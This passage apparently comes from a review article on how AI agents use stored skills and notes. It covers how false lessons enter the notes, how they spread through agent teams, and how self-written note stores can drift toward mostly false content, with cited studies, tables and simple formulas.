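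| As above, plus distracting skills (five in total) | 43.5 | 33.7 |
| Agent searches the public skills and the right ones | 40.1 | 26.7 |
| Agent searches the public skills only | 38.4 | 19.7 |
| No skills | 35.4 | 20.5 |

When Claude could choose which skills to load, it loaded all the right ones in only 49 percent of runs. With distractors in the list, this fell to 31 percent, even though the list had only five skills. Each pass rate comes from 252 runs, so a gap of three or four points could easily be chance, but the overall fall in Claude's pass rate from 55.4 to 38.4 percent is much too large for that.

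A third model, Kimi K2.5, opened at least one skill in 86 percent of runs, against 62 percent for Claude. Yet it passed only 38.9 percent of runs, and forcing it to load everything barely changed that (38.5 percent), so its main problem came after it had opened the files.

Search also misses many of the right skills. A single search with the task description put 47.0 percent of them in the top five results. Letting an agent write its own queries, look at the results and search again raised this to 65.5 percent. When the pool contained no right skills, Kimi and Qwen scored lower than they did with no skills at all. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that irrelevant skills mislead weaker models, although the drops are only two points and one point.

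They also tested whether refining the skills for the task at hand would help. The agent read the task and all the retrieved skills, tried a solution, judged it without access to the tests, and then wrote a new set of skills. With the right skills in the pool, this raised Claude's pass rate from 40.1 to 48.2 percent, close to the 51.2 percent it scored when it didn't have to search. The share of runs in which Claude loaded any skill rose from 44 to 72 percent. Qwen's pass rate rose by about four points, but Kimi's fell from 33.5 to 26.7 percent.

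Refinement didn't help Claude when the right skills were missing from the pool (38.4 percent before, 37.9 after). It helped on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks with no purpose-made skills, where Claude passed 57.7 percent without skills, 61.4 with retrieved skills and 65.5 with refined ones. A model judge had rated the skills retrieved for Terminal-Bench as more relevant. Liu and colleagues conclude that refinement amplifies useful content in the skills but can't make up for its absence. That seems right, but refinement also gives the agent a practice attempt at the task, and the main results don't test a practice attempt without skills. Some of the gain may come from trying twice, as with Agent KB. A kind of refinement that needs less compute, which improved each skill without seeing the task, added only about two points for Claude in the best cases.

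Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, found that choosing the wrong skills may matter less than this suggests. They tested two agents on SkillsBench tasks and enlarged the pool from 5 to 100 skills. The share of opened skills that were right fell from 29.6 to 3.3 percent, but the success rate hardly changed, going from 36.4 to 39.3 percent. The agents opened many skills at once, usually including some of the right ones, and a related skill can contain some of the same steps. However, this experiment's results include no runs without skills, so the flat success rate could also mean that the skills did little at any pool size.

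### Opening pages in a large wiki

Agents may not use a store the way its designer planned. Cochran (2026), in *Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained Wiki Knowledge Bases*, studied a 709-page wiki that a model maintains, and redesigned it so that agents wouldn't have to load its index of about 150 kilobytes for every question. In a pilot, the agent (Claude Opus 4.8) never loaded the index anyway. It inferred the page's likely location from the question and read that page directly.

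Cochran then made answer quality the main outcome, and registered the hypotheses and analysis publicly before the main runs. There were four versions of the wiki with identical page text:

- the original
- a version with a shorter index, because the log of recent activity had its own file
- a version that also had a one-line summary on every page
- a version that also had a keyword search tool, which returned those summaries

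The agent answered each of 40 questions twice for every combination of version and rule set, 960 runs in all. Under the first set of rules, it could read files and, in the last version, use the search tool. The second set also allowed general file search and is the closest to normal use. Under the third, the harness loaded the index into the input, or the search results in the last version.

The full redesign cut the cost per answer by 30, 34 and 58 percent under the three sets of rules. Cochran had predicted a saving only under the third. Shortening the index saved nothing when the agent navigated on its own, the summaries saved a little, and the search tool saved the most. The agent also cited 4.2 pages per answer instead of 6.1. It probably read fewer pages too, but the harness didn't record which ones it opened.

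The evidence on quality is weaker. GPT-5, acting as judge, gave the original wiki's answers 6.30 points out of 8 and the redesigned wiki's 6.32, which easily met the limit Cochran had set in advance of a half-point loss. But Cochran also graded 144 of the answers by hand, and those grades agreed poorly with the judge's. Cohen's kappa was 0.23, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Cochran had planned to revise the rubric and regrade all the answers if kappa fell below 0.60, but did not do so.

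Kappa can be misleadingly low when almost all scores are high, and the two graders gave the same score for correctness 85 percent of the time. They disagreed mainly about citations and padding. On correctness and completeness alone, though, the judge scored the redesigned wiki 0.18 points lower (out of 4), a small but statistically detectable difference. The redesign did worst on questions that require facts from many pages, as one would expect if the agent was reading fewer pages.

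Wu (2026), in *Knowledge-as-Skill*, proposes letting the agent decide whether to consult the knowledge base. Ordinary retrieval fetches passages for every question, even when none are needed. Wu instead keeps a short description of the knowledge base in the agent's input, which for the kettle shop might be "Returns, refunds and postage. Use for any refund request." If the description fits the question, the agent opens an entry file that explains what the knowledge base covers and leaves out, how to navigate it and when to stop looking. Each folder has an index with one sentence on every document. Each document starts with its topic and source, and can also list who verified it and when it may go out of date.

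Wu tested this on 200 questions about a website builder's help centre. A model judge scored the answers 0.889 for factual accuracy, compared with 0.767 reported for a similar system, but the two studies used different models and prompts, and Wu treats the comparison as only a rough indication. Wu also instructed the agent to answer only from the knowledge base, so the test did not cover the central idea, which is that the agent decides whether to look. Vercel's 56 percent suggests that agents can easily get this decision wrong. A model that has seen thousands of return policies in training could answer the kettle email without opening the rulebook, so retrieving every time is probably safer for a shop with unusual rules.

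### Judging whether a note applies

*Skill-Use* (2026) compared loading a skill's full text in advance with listing only names and descriptions. The full text mainly helped models recognise that a skill was relevant. Once a model had selected a skill, it followed the rules about equally well either way.

Relevance is also hard to judge, because a note can be on the right subject and still not fit the case. Jiang and colleagues had a model label what happened in 528 runs with skills, and in 10.0 percent the main problem was that the agent misapplied the skill or ignored it. (The model gave the same label to 0.8 percent of runs that had no skill, so the labels contain some noise.) Often the advice was plausible, but the agent missed a condition or relied on an assumption that no longer held.

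In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked at web tasks that an agent completed without notes but failed with them. They found that the notes could distract the agent from its goal, lead it to rely on a page layout or workflow that didn't match the site, or make it jump to a conclusion without checking. Distraction was the most common problem for the smaller models, accounting for 79 percent of these failures for Qwen3-32B on shopping tasks. At the kettle shop, an agent might see the note about limescale and ask for a photo of the white marks when the customer had only mentioned a leak.

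Writers can make this judgment easier. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) recommends that a skill state which tasks and conditions it covers and when it does not apply. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) links each lesson to the evidence behind it, so the reader can check where the lesson came from and whether the present task is similar enough. For example, the limescale note could link to the email that prompted it.

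### Copying past attempts

When a new task closely resembles a stored one, an agent's output tends to resemble the earlier output stored with it. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) call this "experience-following" in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*. They studied three agents, mostly using GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about health records, one planned paths for a car, and one identified attacks in network traffic. The store held past tasks with the agents' outputs, and the system retrieved one to four of these examples for each new task.

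For the health-records agent, Xiong and colleagues measured the similarity of tasks by comparing embeddings, and the similarity of outputs with a program that detects copied code. As the store grew and the system found closer matches, the outputs became more alike. This is only weak evidence that the agent follows its store, because similar questions have similar correct answers, so an agent that ignored its store would also give similar outputs.

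Their experiments with the contents of the store are more convincing. When they replaced the retrieved outputs with correct ones, the driving agent immediately did better. When they added random errors to a store that was otherwise fixed, its performance dropped sharply within 500 tasks. The agents therefore copied mistakes as well as good solutions. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed correctly under different policies for adding to the store.

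| What goes into the store | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting records only | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every attempt | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Attempts that a model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Attempts that match the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Saving every attempt gave the health-records agent more than 2,400 examples, but it performed worse than with 100. Storing only correct attempts more than doubled its accuracy. The network agent's performance barely changed, so the size of the effect depends on the task. A later section covers what happens when copied mistakes go back into the store and agents copy them again.

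Some records were no use even though the new task closely resembled the old one, and in these cases the agent's output did not resemble the recorded output. Xiong and colleagues call this "misaligned experience replay". Deleting records that had led to poor results, as measured against the correct answers, raised the health-records agent's accuracy from 38.9 to 42.7 percent.

These stores contained raw records of past attempts, and condensed notes seem to have less influence. Zhao and colleagues tampered with both kinds in four memory systems, including ExpeL and Dynamic Cheatsheet. Agents did much worse on most tasks when the raw records were blank or irrelevant, but doing the same to the condensed notes usually made little difference. In ReasoningBank, which stores only condensed notes, removing them lowered success on all four groups of web tasks, but replacing them with irrelevant text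 or meaningless symbols did almost no harm. Some of the benefit apparently came from having a block of advice in the input, whatever it contained, so a fair test of notes should include a condition with irrelevant ones.

The lessons themselves may partly explain this. One example from ExpeL is to look up the exact name when search results are ambiguous, which a capable model would probably do anyway. The "corrupted" version replaces a few words with error markers but is still mostly readable, so the agent unsurprisingly did about as well with it.

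More specific notes seem to affect behaviour through their content. *Skill Use or Skill Theater?* (2026) altered skills for logic and mathematics problems. Renaming a skill or rewording its procedure largely preserved its effect, but putting a different procedure under the original name removed the largest gains. Jiang and colleagues compared skills with cleaned-up records of the attempts that the skills were made from. Agents succeeded in 61.9 percent of runs with the skills, 55.9 percent with the records and 59.1 percent with neither. The records often caused agents to run out of time, so a record can influence an agent more than a skill does and still help it less. Leakage is a concern, because the skills and records both came from earlier attempts at the same tasks.

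### When a note contradicts what the model knows

A note may also conflict with what the reader agent learned in training. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested this with false statements about 450 facts, mostly on films, books and other creative works. Each model was given one false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, and then asked who directed it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 gave the false answer 94 to 100 percent of the time, even for well-known facts. Llama 4 Maverick gave the false answer for only 72 percent of the well-known facts.

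The models adopted the false answer less often if they had answered the question earlier in the conversation. In that case, Claude switched to the false answer for 95 percent of the obscure facts but only 72 percent of the well-known ones. GPT-5.5 behaved almost identically, while Gemini switched nearly every time.

The wording of the instructions mattered most. When told to use only the document, all five models gave the false answer every time. When the models were warned that the document might contain errors and told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer 6 percent of the time, Claude 8 percent, Gemini 12 percent, Llama 51 percent and DeepSeek 71 percent.

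In many of these cases the model didn't know the correct answer to begin with. Without any document, the five models answered only 40 to 62 percent of the questions correctly. The test also used single invented sentences, which are much simpler than real notes. Still, it suggests that a model reading the shop's notes will usually accept the figure of 60 days, whatever other shops do, and would accept a mistaken 45 days just as readily. Telling the model to distrust the notes wouldn't help the shop much, because the model doesn't otherwise know the shop's rules.

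Two texts in the input can also conflict. *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills* (2026) gave nine models a skill together with a retrieved passage. The models followed the skill properly in 78.2 percent of answers when the passage repeated the skill's content, but in only 25.7 percent when it partly contradicted the skill. Reversing the order of the two texts gave the same pattern. An outdated rulebook passage could therefore keep an agent from following a correct note that is also in its input.

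Two skills for the same job can interfere with each other even when their rules are compatible. In *One Skill Takes Over* (2026), a model with both skills in its input followed one in full and ignored the other, including the rules that didn't conflict with anything. When the two skills were merged into one file, the same model followed the rules of both. A refiner agent that finds two notes on refunds should probably merge them, even if they don't conflict.

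## How false lessons get into the notes

A reader agent usually accepts what the writer agent put in its notes, so their accuracy matters a lot. The writer can produce a false note in a single pass, even when it has no old notes to mislead it. Here are five ways this could happen at the kettle shop.

| Source of the error | What happened | The resulting note |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis | An agent counted from the order date and wrongly refused a refund | "Ask for the receipt before deciding on a refund." |
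| Chance | The shop's most reliable courier lost one parcel | "Don't send replacements with this courier." |
| A gap filled by a guess | The rulebook doesn't cover return postage on gifts | "The recipient pays return postage on gifts." |
| A true lesson stated too broadly | Limescale on a kettle was not a fault | "Marks on a kettle are not a fault." |
| Detail lost in summarising | Customers can return faulty goods within 60 days of delivery | "Faulty goods: 60 days." |

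The categories overlap. Once "of delivery" is gone, for example, the next agent may guess that the period starts on the order date. Wrong diagnoses and chance mostly affect notes written from trajectories, since both concern why an attempt worked or failed. The other three can just as easily affect notes written from documents.

### Wrong diagnoses

An agent often learns that it failed without learning why. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) examined public logs of Reflexion on ALFWorld, in which GPT-3.5 made up to 15 attempts at each task. GPT-3.5 wrote at least one reflection on a failure in 50 of the 134 tasks. In 16 of those 50, at least half of the later reflections were near-copies of earlier ones. None of these 121 reflections named the object that the task was about.

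In one task, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in the coffee machine. All 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave, although the agent received the correct task at the start of every attempt. Dixit and colleagues call this "memory confabulation", in which an agent stores a confident false account of its task and keeps acting on it.

They attribute this to the feedback, since a bare "failed" doesn't identify the step that went wrong and the model makes up a plausible reason. Near-copied reflections were less common on programming problems (4 of 23), where a unit test shows which case failed, but with so few problems the difference could easily be chance. When they also had a program list the actions that had no effect and added this list to the reflection prompt, 134 of 156 reflections identified the right object. However, the new prompt also repeated the task description,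 which may explain most of the improvement.

To test whether false reflections did harm, Dixit and colleagues ran the 16 tasks again and wiped the agent's memory before every attempt. The agent solved two of the tasks on the first attempt, though they had taken seven and eight attempts in the original runs. It did not solve the other 14 within ten attempts, so the evidence of harm comes from two tasks.

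Even that comparison is unreliable. The paper counts none of the 16 tasks as solved with memory, but according to its list of attempts in the original runs, the agent solved 12 of them within ten attempts. If the list is right, either the agent did better with its false reflections than with none, or the old and new runs aren't comparable. The analysis may also have matched the old logs to the wrong tasks, which would explain the count of zero.

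GPT-4o-mini, a somewhat newer model, named the right object in all 142 of its reflections but solved only two of the 16 tasks. Reflections that misstate the task may therefore be mostly a problem with older models.

Newer models make subtler mistakes. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) ran 13 copies of an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for 30 hours each, with no assigned task. The island and the agent's context reset every hour, so only the agent's files carried over. One agent wrote a program to juggle two blocks, and the program reported ten successful cycles out of ten. The agent wrongly recorded that it had mastered juggling, and it built a monument to celebrate.

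The agent then tried 50 cycles, and the program reported that all of them had succeeded in 2.4 seconds, although a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to go up and come down. The program had been grabbing each block again just after releasing it. The agent concluded that most of its earlier ten "catches" were probably false too, fixed the timing and corrected its notes. The false lesson came from an apparent success, and the agent found the mistake only because a longer test gave an impossible result.

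### Chance outcomes

Sometimes a good decision fails through bad luck, and there is no mistake to diagnose. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) measured what happens when a model writes a lesson from such a failure, using 256 invented tasks, such as exporting a night's sales records. Each task came with two tools, either of which could do the job. In one example, the better tool had worked in 202 of its last 240 runs and the worse one in 145 of 240. One more failure would lower the better tool's success rate from 84.2 to 83.8 percent, still far above the other's 60.4 percent, so the agent should keep using it.

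For every task, Nakayashiki scripted four versions of the previous run, in which the agent had used either the better or the worse tool and had either succeeded or hit a temporary error. A model wrote a lesson from each run using the instructions of ReasoningBank, one of the memory systems that Zhao and colleagues tampered with. A fresh session of the same model (the reader) then received the full record of both tools, the result of the previous run and one note, and chose which tool to call first next time. Nakayashiki registered the analysis in advance and collected 90,084 answers from 11 models. The table shows the percentage of the time that the reader chose the worse tool.

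| Note given to the reader | After the better tool failed by chance | After the worse tool succeeded by luck |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson written from that run | 11.6 | 0.4 |
| Lesson written from the opposite outcome | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Irrelevant note | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Lessons from chance failures clearly affected the next decision, even though every reader had the record showing that the better tool was still better. Lessons from lucky successes had practically no effect, with Nakayashiki's main estimate at 0.2 percentage points (95 percent interval −0.1 to 0.5). That rules out the ten-point effect set in advance as the limit, but doesn't prove that lucky successes are harmless.

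One possible reason for the difference is that ReasoningBank uses separate instructions for successes and failures. After a failure, it tells the model to work out why the attempt failed and how to prevent this in future, which assumes that the decision was wrong. After a lucky success, the record in the reader's input also contained evidence against the worse tool. An agent without such a record might be easier to mislead, but the study didn't test that.

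Choosing the worse tool was sometimes defensible. Half the tasks included a statement in the record that failures were independent one-off events, and in those tasks the lessons raised the rate of choosing the worse tool by about 4 points. The increase was about 18 points in the other half, where a recent failure might have meant that the tool was broken. The 4-point increase is therefore the better estimate of how much the lessons increased clear mistakes.

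After a chance failure, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool in 39.1 percent of cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 27.7 percent, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. In one lesson, Opus described the failure as "expected variance" and recommended keeping the better tool. Since each model read only its own lessons, the differences could come from how the models wrote the lessons or how they read them.

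A model that ignored a bare order could also still follow a lesson that gave reasons. Nakayashiki gave the readers a note ordering them to use the worse tool, without saying why. Kimi K3 never obeyed it in 1,024 answers, and Grok 4.7 obeyed it four times. But the lessons they wrote themselves after a chance failure led them to the worse tool in 12.5 and 10.5 percent of cases, respectively.

Some of the lesson's effect could come from mentioning the failure a second time. When the reader saw the same lesson after a successful run, it chose the worse tool only 0.2 percent of the time, so the lesson had its effect together with the report of a failure. The study had no condition that mentioned the failure twice without giving the lesson's advice.

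Nakayashiki lowered the rate from 11.6 to 7.5 percent by adding three sentences to the writing instructions, asking the writer to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand. Using the same instruction for successes and failures, with an explicit option to write that nothing needed to change, lowered it to 3.1 percent. Neither change did much for Mistral Large 4, whose rate went from 16.9 percent to 18.4 with the first and 15.2 with the second. All the failures in the study were temporary, so it is unknown whether these instructions would also make a writer overlook a tool that had really broken.

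### Guesses and lessons that go too far

Nakayashiki prints three of the lessons that misled their readers. Some of the advice is sensible, because trying the other tool is a good idea when one fails and the run can continue. But the readers applied it to their first choice in the next run, where it was a bad idea. Some of the lessons made this mistake easier by leaving out the words "in the same run", but one included those words and its reader still switched tools. After one failure of a tool that had worked in 155 of 180 runs, Grok 4.7 wrote a much broader lesson, "Do not pick a tool from long-run averages alone."

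The island agents made the same kind of mistake. One tried to place the island's rock, failed, and recorded as a fact that the rock could not be placed. It later succeeded at a greater height and used the rock as a step towards the island's highest point. A note saying only that the original attempt had failed would have been true, but the agent generalised from that attempt to every position.

An agent also guessed that a ring's stable shape gave it an aerodynamic advantage, because the ring seemed to fly further than other objects. The simulation has no aerodynamics, and the agent had compared measurements that weren't comparable. Such a guess is hard to spot in a store because it looks exactly like the results the agent measured. The same agents correctly worked out other hidden rules of the simulation, such as the rule that an object thrown during a jump picks up some of the thrower's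 speed.

Cloos and colleagues tested whether false notes did any harm by giving the 13 agents four goals, with an hour for each, and comparing them with 13 fresh agents whose memory files were empty. The notes were mostly useful. Experienced agents got an average of 10.3 objects onto the highest point, compared with 3.5 for fresh agents, and 8 of 13 built more than two five-block towers, compared with 2 of 13 fresh agents. But when the goal was to build the tallest tower, two experienced agents stacked only four blocks, fewer than any fresh agent.

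Agent 7, one of the weakest builders, had a false note that placing blocks did not stack them reliably and that it should throw them instead. Cloos and colleagues deleted every mention of this claim from the agent's files, then ran the agent five times with the edited files and five times with the originals. It built significantly taller towers with the edited files.

They made the opposite edit to Agent 2, deleting its correct note that a hard throw of the rock creates new blocks. The island starts with twelve blocks, enough for only two five-block towers. The agent's average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on the other goals didn't change. When they deleted Agent 1's note about throwing during a jump, the agent took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to throw a block onto the highest point. But it got more objects up there when it was free to carry them, probably because it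 went back to placing them by hand. So a true note can also do harm when an agent uses it for the wrong job.

These edits are better evidence than the *Honest Lying* comparison, because the two versions of each agent differed only in the deleted text. But Cloos and colleagues chose the three agents and the notes to delete, and the five runs all tested the same set of files. The experiment shows that one false belief can lower a score, but not how many of the agents' other beliefs were false or how much harm they did.

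### What a summary leaves out

A writer can also turn a correct source into a false note by dropping a word like "may". Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, give an example from a radiology report in which a chronic lung disease was one possible explanation for extra space behind a patient's breastbone. Qwen3-8B's paraphrase stated that the disease was the cause. The paraphrase kept every medical term, but a doctor who relied on it might start treating a disease that nobody had diagnosed.

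Belem and colleagues gave five models 397 sentences from scientific papers and 800 from radiology reports to rewrite. Another model judged which version of each sentence expressed more certainty. On average, 30 to 49 percent of the rewrites changed the level of certainty, depending on the model. Most models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, although Llama 3.3 lowered it more often in the medical text. Larger models weren't reliably better at preserving it. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 27 percent of the radiology sentences it paraphrased, about the same as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

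These figures depend on a subjective judgment about which sentence sounds more certain, and human raters agreed only weakly on it (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement). However, the judging model matched the raters' average opinion better than a typical individual rater did.

For longer texts, the problem was smaller but more one-sided. When models summarised academic abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15 to 25 percent of the claims that could be matched to the source, and raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. Belem and colleagues treat this result as preliminary because they didn't validate the matching against human judgments in the same way.

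A note may be rewritten several times before it reaches its reader, so the experiment also had each model paraphrase its own output five times. Claude Haiku had raised the certainty of 20 percent of the radiology sentences after one rewrite and 40 percent after five. The errors accumulated, but more slowly than if each rewrite had strengthened a fifth of the remaining sentences and weakened none, which would have brought the total to 67 percent (1 − 0.8⁵). In the scientific sentences, nearly all the change came with the first rewrite.

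Repeated rewriting can also change the facts. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) tested this mainly by having models translate texts back and forth, for instance from English to Thai and back with a small Llama model. Less random sampling reduced the distortion in that kind of chain. But Belem and colleagues found that models distorted certainty more often when they always picked the most probable next word, mostly by overstating how certain the text was. Less random sampling may therefore protect the facts in a note but make the note sound more certain than it should.

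Asking the model to be careful has only a limited effect. Instructions to preserve the meaning, invent nothing and keep the original level of certainty reduced the share of distorted paraphrases of scientific sentences from 50.6 to 40.1 percent. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, but that does little to help an agent that reads a single note.

### Doubts and sources lost in hand-offs

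When one agent passes its result to another, the second agent can only question what it is given. *LProp* (2026) uses "handoff" for any step in which earlier results inform later decisions, and points out that if a result arrives without its uncertainty, the next agent may treat a tentative judgment as a firm premise. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that must compare two dates but isn't sure which founder the question refers to. Its final answer compares the dates fluently and leaves out this doubt, so an agent checking the answer doesn't see the uncertainty that should have prompted a closer look.

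*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) measures the loss of sources. In one test case, several web pages state that the invented town of Veramoor was founded in 1204. The pages cite one another, and the citations all lead back to an anonymous forum post whose author admits to guessing. GPT-4o-mini called the date "widely documented". The benchmark has 100 cases like this, all about invented subjects so that no model can know the answer from training, and 96 matching cases with at least two independent, reliable records.

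To test hand-offs, Jiao and colleagues had four older OpenAI models read the pages, write a briefing, and then answer from the briefing alone. When they asked GPT-4o directly about the sources, it identified 97 of the 100 claims as weakly sourced. When it answered from its own briefing, it presented 76 of them as established. When it also received its own label for the sources, the number fell to 3.

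The main problem was that these models didn't use a judgment they were able to make, and an explicit label forced them to use it. Jiao and colleagues conclude that the judgment gets lost in the hand-off and not in the model, which is only partly right. GPT-4o presented 72 of the claims as established even when it had all the pages, and the hand-off made this only slightly worse. The hand-off had a larger effect on GPT-4.1, which went from 62 to 78.

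Stronger models have less trouble reading the pages carefully. When given the pages themselves, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 presented none of the weak claims as established and still accepted over 90 percent of the well-supported ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also avoided the weak claims, but it seems to have relied on the forum post's admission of guessing. When every page was neutrally worded and only the citations revealed the shared origin, Sonnet called 53 of 100 claims established, compared with 4 for GPT-5.5. A summary that leaves out both the admission and the citations removes everything these models could use to identify the weak claims.

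A label can mislead readers if the model that wrote it misjudged the evidence. Jiao and colleagues also gave four reader models labels from a deliberately weak model, which had wrongly marked 41 of the weak cases as independently supported. Given these labels, the readers presented the claim as established in 159 of 164 answers. At the kettle shop, a writer that guesses who pays return postage on gifts should label this as a guess, but labeling won't help if the writer mistakes its guess for a rule.

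### Spread between agents in a team

Other studies plant a mistake in a team of agents and measure how far it spreads. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) compared the loss of accuracy in differently organised teams, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, introduced one false claim and tracked the share of agents that repeated or relied on it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared teams with single agents in 260 configurations and estimated the factor by which errors multiplied.

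| Team structure | Accuracy lost with a faulty agent (points) | Agents that adopted a false claim (%) | Error multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent supervises or coordinates | 5.5 | 100 | 4.4 |
| Chain | 23.7 | 92 | – |
| Agents exchange messages as equals | 10.5 | 98 | – |
| Agents work separately and the system combines their results | – | – | 17.2 |

The columns measure different things, and their results for teams with a central agent seem to conflict. The difference probably depends on what that agent does. In the 2024 experiments, the supervising agent saw several versions of the answer and could notice when one was wrong. Kim and colleagues likewise credit a check by the coordinator before the results are combined. If the central agent accepts a claim without checking it and passes it on, every other agent receives it. The figure of 17.2 reflects separate mistakes that no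 one caught, rather than mistakes that spread, since those agents don't read each other's work.

Xie and colleagues fitted a simple model, similar to those for infections, to their results. Each teammate that repeats a false claim has a probability β of convincing a given reader in each round. If k teammates repeat it and act independently, the probability that the reader adopts it in that round is

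p = 1 − (1 − β)ᵏ

For teams of equals, the best fit was β = 0.37. At that value, one teammate convinces a reader 37 percent of the time, two 60 percent and three 75 percent. This is the Veramoor problem again, because extra teammates make the claim more convincing even though they may all have got it from the same place. Agents almost never gave up the claim once they had adopted it. The estimated probability that an agent drops it in a given round was between 0 and 2.5 percent.

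A writer, a refiner and a reader form a chain, the structure that lost the most accuracy in the 2024 experiments. Each agent in a chain receives only one version of the result, so it can't catch errors by comparing versions. A refiner that gets both the draft and the original rulebook passage can compare them, but one that gets only "Faulty goods: 60 days" can't detect that two words are missing.

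## How errors reinforce themselves when agents read and rewrite their own notes

If an agent saves its answers as notes and reads them later, one false note can lead to more. Suppose a store holds n notes on a question and a share f of them are false. The agent reads some notes, answers the question and adds its answer to the store. If g(f) is the probability that the new note is false, the expected false share becomes

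f′ = (n·f + g(f)) / (n + 1)

For example, the kettle shop might have ten notes on how long customers have to return faulty goods, and nine of them might give 45 days instead of 60. Then n = 10 and f = 0.9. An agent that adds another false note 95 percent of the time raises the expected share to 9.95/11, or about 0.905. An agent that does so 60 percent of the time lowers it to 9.6/11, or about 0.873. In general,

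f′ − f = (g(f) − f) / (n + 1)

so the store gets worse when g(f) is greater than f and recovers when it is smaller. An agent that is wrong 60 percent of the time still improves this store, because its notes are better on average than the ones already there. By the same reasoning, an agent that is wrong only 20 percent of the time would damage a store in which 10 percent of the notes are false. Each new note also matters less as the store grows, since n + 1 is in the denominator.

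Something like this probably happened to Xiong and colleagues' health-records agent, which got worse when it saved every attempt.

### Stores that end up mostly true or mostly false

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, ran this loop with five open models of 8 to 27 billion weights. They invented facts that no model could know, such as a figure of 68.91 million for a company called Baldrix Holdings. Each false note gave the figure with one digit changed. The store started with ten notes, either one or nine of them false. At each of 150 steps, the software picked eight notes at random, asked the model a plain question and added the answer to the store. It never removed notes or warned the model that some might be wrong.

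The software also logged how many of the eight notes were false each time. From this, Chen and colleagues calculated the "copy function" γ, which is the probability that the model gives a false answer when a certain fraction of the notes it reads are false. The number of false notes in a random draw varies, so g(f) is the average of γ over the possible draws. With k notes per draw,

g(f) = Σⱼ P(j of the k notes are false) · γ(j/k)

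When an error is still rare (f is small), the model hardly ever draws more than one false note, and it draws exactly one with a probability of about k·f. If it makes no mistakes when all the notes are true, then g(f) ≈ k·f·γ(1/k), which is greater than f when γ(1/k) > 1/k. With eight notes, a rare error therefore spreads if a single false note among them changes the model's answer more than one time in eight.

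Chen and colleagues tested the 1/k threshold on 36 real capitals from Wikidata, using another capital as the false answer and starting with one false note in ten. The threshold correctly predicted whether the false share would rise or fall in 353 of 360 runs. They measured copying on the same runs whose outcomes they were predicting, which makes the result a little less impressive.

A stricter test with the invented facts measured the copy function on half the topics and used it to simulate how often runs on the other half would end mostly false. These predictions were only about 15 percent less accurate than predictions for the measured topics. But an earlier version, based on just three topics, predicted that 8.5 percent of the runs with Gemma 3 would end mostly false, and 68.2 percent did. A model's tendency to copy evidently varies a lot between topics.

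The final shares of false notes clustered near the two extremes. In 220 runs that started with 90 percent of their notes false, 39 ended with at most 31 percent false, 173 ended with more than 51 percent false, and eight ended in between. The average was 79 percent, but only 18 runs finished within ten points of it. The median was 98 percent.

In two runs with Gemma 3, the first draw contained seven false notes out of eight. In one run, the model gave the true figure anyway and went on to write it 148 times in 150 steps. The store ended 7 percent false. In the other, the model copied the false figure and never wrote the true one, and the store ended 99 percent false. Luck alone doesn't explain the difference, because the two runs used different invented facts, and across the 220 runs the choice of fact explained far more of the variation than the choice of model.

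Comparing g(f) with f predicts these endings poorly because it only gives the expected next step. For four of the five models, g(0.9) was below 0.9, so the store should have tended to recover, but more than two-thirds of each model's runs ended mostly false. A few early false answers raise the false share, which makes the next false answer more likely. When Chen and colleagues simulated a reader that gave false answers 30 percent of the time whatever the notes contained, 113 of 300 runs ended in the middle range.

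But they can't fully explain why the outcome is settled so early. In the first 15 runs, the direction of change after two steps matched the outcome in 12, and waiting until step 30 gave no better prediction. They expected a larger starting store to make the outcomes more alike, but an eightfold increase made almost no difference.

A store of mostly correct notes could also become mostly false. This happened in half of the 20 runs with Gemma 3 that started with one false note in ten. Two larger commercial models, both now old, did no better. When nine notes in ten were false at the start, the notes were still mostly false at the end of all 20 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14 of 20 with GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues had predicted that fewer than half of these runs would end that way.

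Prior knowledge made the models less likely to copy an error. When all eight notes were false, they copied the error 71 percent of the time for the real capitals they had learned least well, 41 percent for those they had learned best, and every time for the invented facts. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the invented facts as a worst case, but the kettle shop's return period is close to that case, because a model can't have learned the period in training.

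### Verified notes and other remedies

Because nothing ever leaves this store, the true notes it starts with limit how bad it can get. Suppose it starts with n₀ notes, a of which are false, and the agent then adds W notes that are all false. The false share is

(a + W) / (n₀ + W)

With 10 notes, 9 of them false, and 150 more false ones, this is 159/160, or 99.4 percent. Of the 44 runs with Gemma 3, 28 ended exactly there. If people also add R notes that they have verified, the ceiling becomes

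(a + W) / (n₀ + W + R)

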